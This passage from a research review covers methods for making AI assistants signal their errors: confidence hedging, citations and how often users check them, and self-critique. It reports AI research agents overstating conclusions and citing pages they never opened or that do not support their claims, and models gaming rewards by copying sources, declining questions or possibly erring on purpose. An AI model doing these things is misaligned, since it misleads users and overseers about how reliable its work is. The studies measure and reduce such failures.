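Llama's results also show that a model can learn to report its internal uncertainty faithfully even when that uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. After RLMF, Llama answered 41% of the questions correctly, and the consistency of its answers had a Brier score of 0.26 as a predictor of whether they were correct. Stating 41% confidence for every answer would have scored better, at 0.24. Qwen's consistency was a better predictor, with a Brier score of 0.19 at 57% accuracy.

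Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare their rewritten RLMF answers with those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. People preferred the RLMF answers 95% to 98% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability to the context. The comparison measured the quality of the wording, but not whether the hedges helped anyone reject or check a wrong answer.

### Training on a listener's reaction

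Two methods from 2024 include the reader's reaction in training, and their developers tested the results on people. The models are now long out of date, but the human tests are still worth examining because Eikema and colleagues used an automated judge and Liu and colleagues asked people only about wording.

In LACIE, short for Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence, a "speaker" model answers trivia questions and a "listener" model decides whether to accept each answer. The listener stands in for a lay user, so the researchers told it to pretend to know nothing about the world and to judge only the phrasing. It still tended to accept answers it would have given itself, so they also blanked out the answer, leaving text such as "I'm 100% sure that [blank] wrote Paradise Lost."

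The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 questions and ranked them by what happened:

1. The listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.
2. The listener rejected a right answer.
3. The listener accepted a wrong answer.

They then used direct preference optimization, which trains the model to make the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The ranking uses the answer key as well as the listener's reaction, so a confident wrong answer always ranks lower, even though ordinary raters may prefer it.

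The listener responds to the whole text, so LACIE can train tone and level of detail as well as hedges. After training, Mistral-7B hedged more, said "I don't know" more often and gave more detail when it was right. It declined 25% of the questions, up from 1% before training. The untrained model had answered 33% of those questions correctly, compared with 62% of the rest, so the trained model tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong. It did this even though its training examples contained no refusals.

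Training on correctness alone helped less. Across the three base models tested, the listener's AUROC was 13 percentage points higher on average with LACIE. The effect of LACIE also carried over to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, where the share of truthful replies rose from 27% to 55%. The share of informative replies fell from 99% to 90%, because a reply such as "I don't know" is truthful but gives the user no information.

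Training tone also has a drawback. When asked in what month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model gave its confidence as 100% and its reason as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this offputting. It could also be dangerous when the model makes the same error every time. If that error were a wrong dose, a model trained to sound authoritative when its confidence is high would make the dose more persuasive.

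### LACIE's test on people

For the human test, the researchers chose 100 trivia questions, half of which the original Mistral-7B had answered correctly. Five American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk decided whether to accept answers from the original model and the trained one. The researchers excluded answers to questions the workers said they already knew, leaving 79 from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

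| Decision | Original model | Trained with LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a wrong answer (calculated from the totals) | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, and the number of right answers they rejected rose only from 6 to 7. The share of correct decisions rose from 52% to 69%. Some of the 24 rejections in the last row may have been of replies that gave no answer, which are easy to reject.

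Overreliance fell and underreliance barely rose, which is what a flag should achieve. But the sample is very small. With 37 correct answers from each model, the test could easily have missed a rise of ten percentage points in the share that people rejected. Only five people made all the decisions, so the result also depends heavily on how they interpreted hedges.

The workers were also unusually well prepared to notice doubt. They had passed a screening test that included accepting confident answers and rejecting unsure ones. Their instructions were to treat each answer as coming from a teammate in a trivia game and to reject any that was less than 50% likely to be right. Under the scoring system in the instructions, accepting a wrong answer carried twice the penalty of rejecting a right one. About half the answers were wrong, so it helped to be suspicious.

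A patient asking about labetalol has none of these cues. Nobody asks them to accept or reject the dose, most of the assistant's earlier answers were probably right, and they may be skimming. But the stakes are much higher than in a game, which could make the patient more careful.

The test also leaves out what people do after they doubt an answer, because the researchers told workers not to look anything up. A patient who doubts a dose shouldn't just reject it, since they still need to know how much to take. LACIE's results suggest that training can make a model's doubt easier to recognize, but they don't show whether people would then call a pharmacist.

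### Rewarding a reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues' method, Linguistic Calibration, trains models to write paragraphs with several hedged claims. The reward depends on how well a reader can then answer a related question.

To get a model that hedges at all, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs on each topic from Llama 2 7B, had Claude 2 summarise them, and fine-tuned Llama on the summaries. For example, if seven of the eight paragraphs named the same band, the summary would express high confidence in that name.

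In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose the paragraph says there is a 70% chance that labetalol treatment starts at 100 mg, which is the right answer, and a 30% chance that it starts at 200 mg. If the reader adopts these figures, the reward is ln 0.7, or about −0.36. If the paragraph instead says 500 mg without hedging, the reader gives the right dose a probability of zero. The reward would then be negative infinity, but the researchers set a minimum of about −9.2.

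This reward depends on the probability the reader assigns to the right answer, so it doesn't encourage deliberate failure the way a logarithmic score for the model's confidence in its own answer does. A deliberately wrong answer gives the reader no reason to believe the right one, so the model loses points however little confidence it states.

In the human test, people read paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions and reported the probability that each paragraph gave to its top answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities was 0.12, compared with 0.40 for a version of Llama trained only for factual accuracy. Accuracy was about 60% for both. The version trained only on summaries had an ECE of 0.16, so the summaries accounted for most of the improvement.

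The comparison model rarely expressed doubt, and people took its statements as 100% certain, so its ECE of 0.40 is its error rate. The improvement comes both from expressing doubt at all and from expressing it accurately.

We can learn little from the test about how people read ambiguous hedges. Many of the trained model's confidence statements were percentages, and the researchers told readers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. Of 117 workers, only 32 passed the first screening test, and the researchers kept the best 15 after a second. They later removed five because their readings no longer agreed well with Claude's. Even for the remaining ten, the correlation between their readings and Claude's of the trained model's confidence was only 0.63. These careful readers were extracting a stated probability, whereas an ordinary user has to decide what "I believe" means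 and how to act on it.

The method also transferred poorly to medicine. On biomedical questions written by experts, with Claude as the reader, accuracy was 39% and the ECE was 0.34. That ECE is much better than the 0.62 of the model trained for accuracy, but a typical forecast was still off by about a third of the scale.

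## Citations: whether they support the answer, and whether users open them

A patient who reads "I'm less sure about the maximum" still has to find the maximum dose of labetalol, and a link to the prescribing information gives them a place to look. Searching for sources can also improve the answer, because it gives the assistant information from outside the model. Even a model that gives the starting dose as 500 mg in every sample could get it right after finding a page that lists 100 mg.

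If the answer is still wrong, a link protects the patient only when the linked page gives the right dose and the patient opens it.

### How an answer gets its sources

Most assistants that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which has three steps:

1. A search finds documents that may be relevant to the question.
2. A program selects passages from them and adds these to the model's prompt.
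3. The model writes an answer based on the passages and links its sentences to them.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common setup. A program splits the documents into chunks and represents each as a list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can retrieve the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's.

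An assistant that searches the web may cite a page after reading only a short extract of it in the search results. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined 65 research reports from each of two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An extract that short might include a dose but leave out the sentence limiting it to certain patients.

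Retrieval can still make answers much more accurate. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared the same models with and without access to clinical guidelines. According to an automated judge, retrieval cut the hallucination rate from 42% to 4%.

Developers began training models to cite sources in 2021 and 2022. OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, collected passages and wrote an answer citing them. DeepMind's GopherCite quoted its evidence word for word. Both learned partly from people's choices between pairs of answers. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so newer methods often use a small model to check whether the cited passages support each sentence.

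### Two ways to count support

Suppose an assistant answers the labetalol question in five sentences, with six links.

| Sentence | Links | Links that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Labetalol treats high blood pressure. | 1 | 1 |
| The usual starting dose is 100 mg twice daily. | 3 | 1 |
| Take the tablets with food. | 1 | 1 |
| The maximum is 1,200 mg a day. | 1 | 0 |
| Older patients may need a lower dose. | 0 | 0 |

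Three of the five sentences (60%) have a link that supports them, and three of the six links (50%) support their sentence. Researchers often call these shares citation recall and citation precision.

The two measures capture different problems. An assistant could support every sentence but hide the useful links among many irrelevant ones. It could also attach one perfect link and leave the rest of the answer unsupported. Some audits apply a stricter standard that requires the whole answer to be supported, and this answer doesn't meet it.

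An unsupported sentence may still be true. The sentence about older patients is reasonable advice, but the reader can't tell it from the wrong maximum dose without looking both up.

### Why rewarding support teaches copying

Models can raise their share of supported sentences in ways that don't help readers, even though that share seems a natural reward for training. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. They then tested the model on factual questions that need long answers.

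| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied from sources | Average length | Questions declined | Expected facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 words | 6% | 46% |
| Reward for support | 99% | 73% | 14 words | 0% | 28% |
| Same, with a limit on how far the model can change | 92% | 39% | 60 words | 15% | 42% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 words | 65% | 20% |

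With the plain reward, almost every sentence was supported, but the answers became short extracts that left out much of what the question asked for. Before training, sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was the easiest way to raise its score. When the researchers penalized copying, the model declined to answer most questions or wrote empty sentences such as "The song was released."

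Their solution, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Fewer than half its words are in runs of five or more copied from the passages.
- The checking model would not accept it on the basis of the question alone, which rules out empty sentences.
- The passages support it.

Training then compares each sentence with all the others in the eight sampled answers to that question. The new method always ranks a copied sentence last, whereas the plain reward makes every sentence in a high-scoring answer more likely, including copied ones.

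The share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported fell by a median of 38% across four models and five sets of questions. The models also wrote more supported sentences of their own. For Llama-3.1-8B, human annotators found that 24.8% of sentences were still unsupported after training, down from 33.2%.

The method also made models decline to answer less often, including on questions that the passages didn't answer. In those cases, the automated judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. A model trained this way could stop telling the patient when it found no source for the dose, which is one of the most useful flags that retrieval makes possible. Pham and colleagues suggest combining their method with training on when to refuse.

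Copying a source word for word is sometimes useful. For a drug dose, the exact line from the prescribing information is probably better than a paraphrase. Pham and colleagues accept that the plain reward already works for applications that need verbatim quotation.

Developers can also reward citations directly, as *MCite-RL* (2026) does for answers based on images and text. Even without such a reward, citation precision rose slightly during training, but it soon levelled off. Adding the reward improved precision on both familiar and unfamiliar material. It also lowered the entropy of the model's output, which *MCite-RL* treats as a sign of more confident and robust answers. This could be a drawback for flagging errors, since a model can become more certain of its wording without becoming more accurate.

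### Sources added after the answer

An assistant can also write its answer from memory and look for sources afterwards. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a simple system of this kind for an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. ChatGPT answered a question, then a program sent the answer to Google and used the top results as citations.

These sources did not influence the answer. If ChatGPT had given 500 mg as the starting dose of labetalol, a search for that answer might well have found the official leaflet, because the leaflet and the answer are about the same drug. A patient would then see a wrong dose with an official source beside it, and would find the error if they opened the leaflet.

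A model that cites while writing can still misread a passage or attach the wrong link. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a comparison of the two approaches that found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved. An assistant may have found a page that contradicts its answer but not cited it.

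### What audits of citations find

AI assistants often used to cite pages that don't exist. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), models without web access produced valid URLs only 40% to 70% of the time. Web search has mostly solved this, and the main problem now is citations to real pages that cover the right topic but don't support the claim.

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models the same search tools and 130 research questions. They then retrieved each cited page and had another model judge it. These are the results for four of the models:

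| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who only glances at the page would therefore miss most of the failures. Someone who clicks a link and lands on a respectable page about the right drug may stop there, without finding the line about the dose.

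More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that their cited sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages.

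These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. When a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers treated it as a citation for all the preceding sentences without a link, although it may have applied only to the last one. They also counted a claim as unsupported when the judge was uncertain. Newer versions of all the models now exist, and the test used the researchers' own search agent, so the results may not match those of consumer apps.

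Other audits also find that a substantial minority of claims lack support. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that 27% of the claims it tested from AI research reports were unsupported, not counting claims its researchers had deliberately altered. Some of the unsupported claims had no identifiable source, and others cited the wrong paper.

In the main medical audit, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven older models on 800 common medical questions. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. An automated system made these judgments, but in the 2024 version of the study, the system agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

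A patient who wanted to check an answer's citations themselves would have a lot to read. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, which cited on average 7 to 15 sources per response.

### When the source supports a wrong answer

A sentence can match its source and still mislead the reader. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found an example while collecting AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. When they searched for government policies to fight inflation, the summary included raising public spending and cutting taxes, citing an article about how governments fight deflation. These measures counter falling prices, so they would tend to make inflation worse.

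The same could happen with labetalol if an assistant cited a page on injections for a question about tablets. A source may also be out of date or wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions that a reader of health advice needs answered: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. A patient can answer the first by clicking and perhaps the second by reading carefully, but the third often requires medical knowledge. *Detecting Citation Veneer* uses "citation veneer" for answers that look well sourced but are wrong or poorly supported.

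An answer can also overstate what its sources found, which Singha Roy and colleagues call smoothing. One example is a research report's claim that a method "fundamentally resolves" a machine learning problem, when the evidence showed only that the method reduces it. Each cited paper may support part of such a claim, so a check that looks for some support in each source would miss the overstatement.

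To measure smoothing, the researchers had one model search the cited documents for evidence supporting each main conclusion, and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions scored 3 or higher, meaning materially overstated, ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These scores are partly subjective. In a sample that people also scored, one annotator gave 3 or higher to 62% of the conclusions that the judge had.

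The researchers then tried two remedies, giving models the full text of their sources and instructing them to match their claims to the evidence. These are the shares of conclusions that were materially overstated:

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and the instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of its sources | 23% | 51% |
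| Full text and the instructions | 12% | 25% |

Having models read the sources and asking them for limitations worked much better together than either did alone. A model can hardly mention a limitation it hasn't read, and even after reading about one, it may leave it out unless asked. The improved reports usually kept the same conclusions but worded them less absolutely, so reading the sources also made the models' hedging more accurate.

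### Why a link is a weak flag

A link shows readers where to check a claim, but not that they need to. In the five-sentence answer above, the right starting dose and the wrong maximum both have links. The links look the same, so they don't single out the doubtful sentence as a hedge would, and the patient may well take them as a sign that someone has already checked both doses.

A missing link can be a better warning. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 29 of the 308 participants wrote that they had given a different answer from the assistant's when it cited no sources. One called the absence of links "a red flag". This warning works only if the assistant leaves out links when it has no good source. If a system attaches the top search results to every answer, its wrong answers will nearly always have links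 too.

### Whether links make people trust an answer more

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 people each asked the system ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations appeared as small numbers, and hovering over one showed its web address. For some participants, the researchers replaced the search results with random links from earlier participants' questions.

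Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. If people had judged the evidence, five relevant sources should have raised trust more than one did, so this suggests that they responded mainly to the presence of a citation.

Ding and colleagues also conclude that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In their statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so trust was only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. They didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance. They made one direct comparison, using only the random citations that people had checked, and found no significant difference in trust from answers without citations.

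People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Participants chose when to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to look at its sources, so the doubt may have come first. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation because they regard checking on someone as a sign of distrust. If checking itself reduced trust, finding a random link should have made people more suspicious of later answers, but the researchers saw no such effect. To measure the effect of checking, they would have had to randomly assign people to check or not.

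Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 American adults each rated Google's AI summaries for nine search questions. Participants who saw the summaries with reference links trusted them only 0.09 points more on a 7-point scale than those who saw them without links. The effect was larger for people without a college degree, who may have fewer other ways to judge an answer.

For seven of the questions, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. But most of the bad links were broken, which participants could discover only by clicking them, and Li and Aral recorded clicks anywhere on the page, not clicks on the links specifically. The result may therefore be due more to how few people opened the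 links than to how people react to a bad source.

Li and Aral also tested a display that does mark doubtful claims. For some participants, they highlighted sentences in orange where they had found conflicting evidence online. Some of these participants also saw well-supported sentences highlighted in green. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and participants spent less time on highlighted answers than on plain ones. The highlighted answers had no links, so people who noticed a doubtful sentence had no easy way to check it. Combining highlights with links might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

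### How often people open the links

The best evidence on whether people open citations in ordinary use comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app, and recorded 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to results pages with a summary.

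Users clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary, compared with 16% without. The summaries can't be assumed to cause all of this difference, because they appear more often for questions and long searches, which people may be more likely to abandon anyway. Still, few users seem to have tried to verify the summary.

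Google objected that Pew's method was flawed and its searches unrepresentative. Google has also claimed that AI answers might bring websites more clicks, but The Decoder notes in *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* that this conflicts with Pew's results.

The method has weaknesses. Pew couldn't see the pages people saw in March, so it reran the searches in April and assumed the results were similar. It also counted only the first three links in each summary, although many have more. The true rate could therefore be somewhat higher than 1%, but it would have to be many times higher for users to be checking most summaries through their links.

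People report clicking much more often than this. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, about a third said they always or often click on the links in AI search answers. If a third of users clicked on links in even half the summaries they saw, the overall rate would be about 17%. So people probably overestimate how often they click. They may also have overestimated how often they verify AI answers in the survey by Warren and colleagues, where 95% said they do so at least sometimes.

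Part of the gap may come from what each study counts. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, but they did so for only 10% of the answers. Someone who checks occasionally could truthfully say they check citations, even if they leave nine answers in ten unchecked. Even these figures are generous, because "checking" only meant moving the mouse over a number to see an address.

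Many searches are also low-stakes. Pew didn't report clicks separately for health questions, so its 1% figure could be far too low for searches where checking matters most.

### Whether links improve people's decisions

Kim and colleagues measured what people decided, scoring right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, along with responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each response was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity.

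| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Participants with no other help accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often matched participants' intuition.

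Links alone reduced overreliance by 10 percentage points and underreliance by 6. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer, whether right or wrong. Most real assistants explain their answers, so the more realistic comparison is between explanations with and without links. Adding links to an explanation cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 77%.

Which display is best depends on how often the assistant is right. If it were right on 90% of such questions, the rates in the table imply that people would be right 74% of the time with explanations and links, and 69% with links alone. But adding explanations would also lead people to accept more of the wrong answers, so links alone may still be safer for questions about drug doses.

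Participants clicked at least one link in 22% to 28% of the tasks where links were available. They were no more likely to click when the answer was wrong, so they don't seem to have sensed which answers needed checking. Clicking still seems to have helped. Links alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, and people clicked in 28% of those tasks. If the whole reduction came from people who clicked, more than a third of them must have changed their minds. In written comments, 45 participants said they rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

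Links also made people more confident after they saw a wrong answer. When that answer had no explanation, participants' average confidence in their final answer was 5.4 out of 7 with links and 4.9 without, although 68% of those with links still gave a wrong final answer.

The study's conditions made links more likely to help. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the error. A real assistant's wrong answer may come from a page with the same mistake. Participants also had only three links to check and a yes-or-no question to answer, and they had to give a final answer. They clicked far more often than Google users in Pew's data, but most of them still accepted the wrong answers.

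Some participants noticed errors without opening any citations. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. With only three such explanations, the difference may partly be due to the particular questions.

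Users can find some contradictions in an answer through arithmetic or careful reading, without expertise. A patient could notice that an answer gives the starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg in one sentence and 100 mg in another, but would probably miss a contradiction that depends on knowing how the drug works. Kim and colleagues warn that inconsistencies may have little effect when they are hard to detect. They suggest highlighting inconsistencies for users, but the assistant would first have to find them in its own answer.

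## Self-critique and claim checking

In self-critique, a model reviews its own draft answer to find contradictions and other errors. The assistant can then either correct the draft without telling the user or show the user what it found.

Suppose a user asks which spacecraft have visited Neptune, and the model drafts this answer:

> Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have visited Neptune. It flew past the planet in August 1986. Neptune's largest moon is Triton.

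The date is wrong. Voyager 2 passed Neptune in August 1989, and 1986 is the year it passed Uranus.

### Three ways to check the date

The simplest check is to have the model reread its draft. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with three prompts:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It reviews its answer and reports any problems.
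3. It answers the question again, using the review.

The weakness is that "August 1986" is in the prompt during the review, and models tend to repeat false statements that appear in their prompt.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, avoid this by hiding the draft during the check:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that test the draft's claims, such as "When did Voyager 2 fly past Neptune?"
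3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and notes any conflicts.
5. It rewrites the draft.

If the model answers "1989" in step 3, at least one of the two dates is wrong. A yes-or-no question such as "Did Voyager 2 fly past Neptune in August 1986?" puts the wrong date back into the prompt, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found that such questions worked less well.

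Both methods rely on information already in the model. A developer can instead have a program split the answer into claims, search for evidence on each one, and ask a model whether the results support or contradict it. A page about the mission would give 1989, and the assistant could correct the date or mark it as doubtful. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines verification questions with retrieval, and warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers without outside data.

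For some claims, the assistant can run code instead of searching. This works well for arithmetic but wouldn't have caught the wrong date. If the draft added that the flyby came nine years after the launch in August 1977, a program would confirm the subtraction because it would use the same wrong date.

### Why rereading can make answers worse

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell when models reviewed their own reasoning without help:

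| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction, but they relied on an answer key, which an assistant talking to a real user doesn't have. They stopped the model as soon as its answer matched the key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

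Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. Asking for a review may also have pushed the models to change their answers. Llama 2's original accuracy was 62.0%. After one review, it fell to 43.5% when the prompt asked the model to report any serious problems, and to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify whether its answer was correct.

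Chain-of-Verification did better, though on a different kind of task. Dhuliawala and colleagues had Llama 65B write short biographies, and an automated checker measured the share of facts it could support. Chain-of-Verification raised that share from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures suggests that unsupported facts fell by about half, from 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

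Hiding the draft from the model while it answered its own questions accounted for some of the improvement, raising the share from 61% to 64%. Adding the explicit comparison in step 4 raised it to 71%.

The method works because models can often answer a separate question correctly about a fact that they get wrong in a longer answer. Only about 17% of the names were right when Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, but it was right about 70% of the time when it answered a separate question about each person.

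### Training a model to criticise answers

These early results came from prompting models without training them for the task. Developers have since tried several kinds of training.

One approach is to have people write critiques for the model to imitate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid people to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to do the same. They also trained it to say whether a summary had any flaw at all. Comparing the two skills suggested that the model could detect some flaws it didn't put into words, and they found no clear sign of this gap closing in larger models.

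Raters have trouble judging critiques of answers they don't understand. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, addressed this problem by planting errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. Reinforcement learning on these rankings produced CriticGPT, which caught more planted bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

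A developer could plant errors in the same way, for example by changing 1989 to 1986 in a correct answer. But planted errors may differ from the ones models make, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge.

Another approach is to reward successful corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned a Gemini model on examples of its own corrections, but the model learned to change its answers little or not at all. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model can score just as well by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

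Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second attempt while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to what it would have written before training. In the second stage, each right attempt earns a point, and the model gets a bonus for improving or a penalty for getting worse. These are the rewards if the bonus is worth two points:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward |
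|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

By this arithmetic, a model could earn more by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy on mathematics problems rose during training:

| | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
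| Second attempt right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers corrected (share of all problems) | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answers spoiled (share of all problems) | 15.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone on its second attempt. Before training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. Even after training, the model left about 85% of its wrong first answers uncorrected.

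### Rewarding an honest review

SCoRe trains a model to fix its errors but doesn't require it to flag the ones it can't fix. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do both. They had found that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws.

In one training method, the model writes a proof, lists the proof's faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A checking model then scores the proof too. The checker's score for the proof counts for 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how close the model's own score is to the checker's and on whether the faults it lists are real. A correct proof with an accurate review earns 1. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and explains why it fails can still earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof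 perfect earns nothing.

The checker could have earned full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported faults were real, and included its verdict in the checker's reward. The average quality of the checker's reviews, as judged by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores for the proofs were no less accurate.

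The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs, as a flag should. However, only a reader with mathematical training could use its reviews of its own proofs.

The training depended on mathematicians who graded the first proofs and reviews. Automated grading replaced them in the last two rounds. For medical or legal answers, a developer would need specialists in those fields.

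### Whether reasoning models correct themselves

Current models often write "wait" or "let me check" in their reasoning, which looks like self-correction. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often this changes the answer. They took 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models and found every point where the model reached a possible answer.

Over 90% of the reflections after a model had reached an answer left a right answer right or a wrong answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

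The method misses any error that a model fixes before its first answer, so it probably understates how much checking helps. Even so, seeing that a model has "double-checked" its work shouldn't reassure a user much.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models would correct the same error when it was inserted into the user's message and when it was inserted into their own answer. Across 14 models without reasoning training, models reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of this gap, as did fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction. Tsui also found that ordinary training data contains almost no examples of writers correcting a mistake midway, which may be why models rarely do it.

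Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, they found that open models often fixed errors inserted into their reasoning, even without special training in long reasoning.

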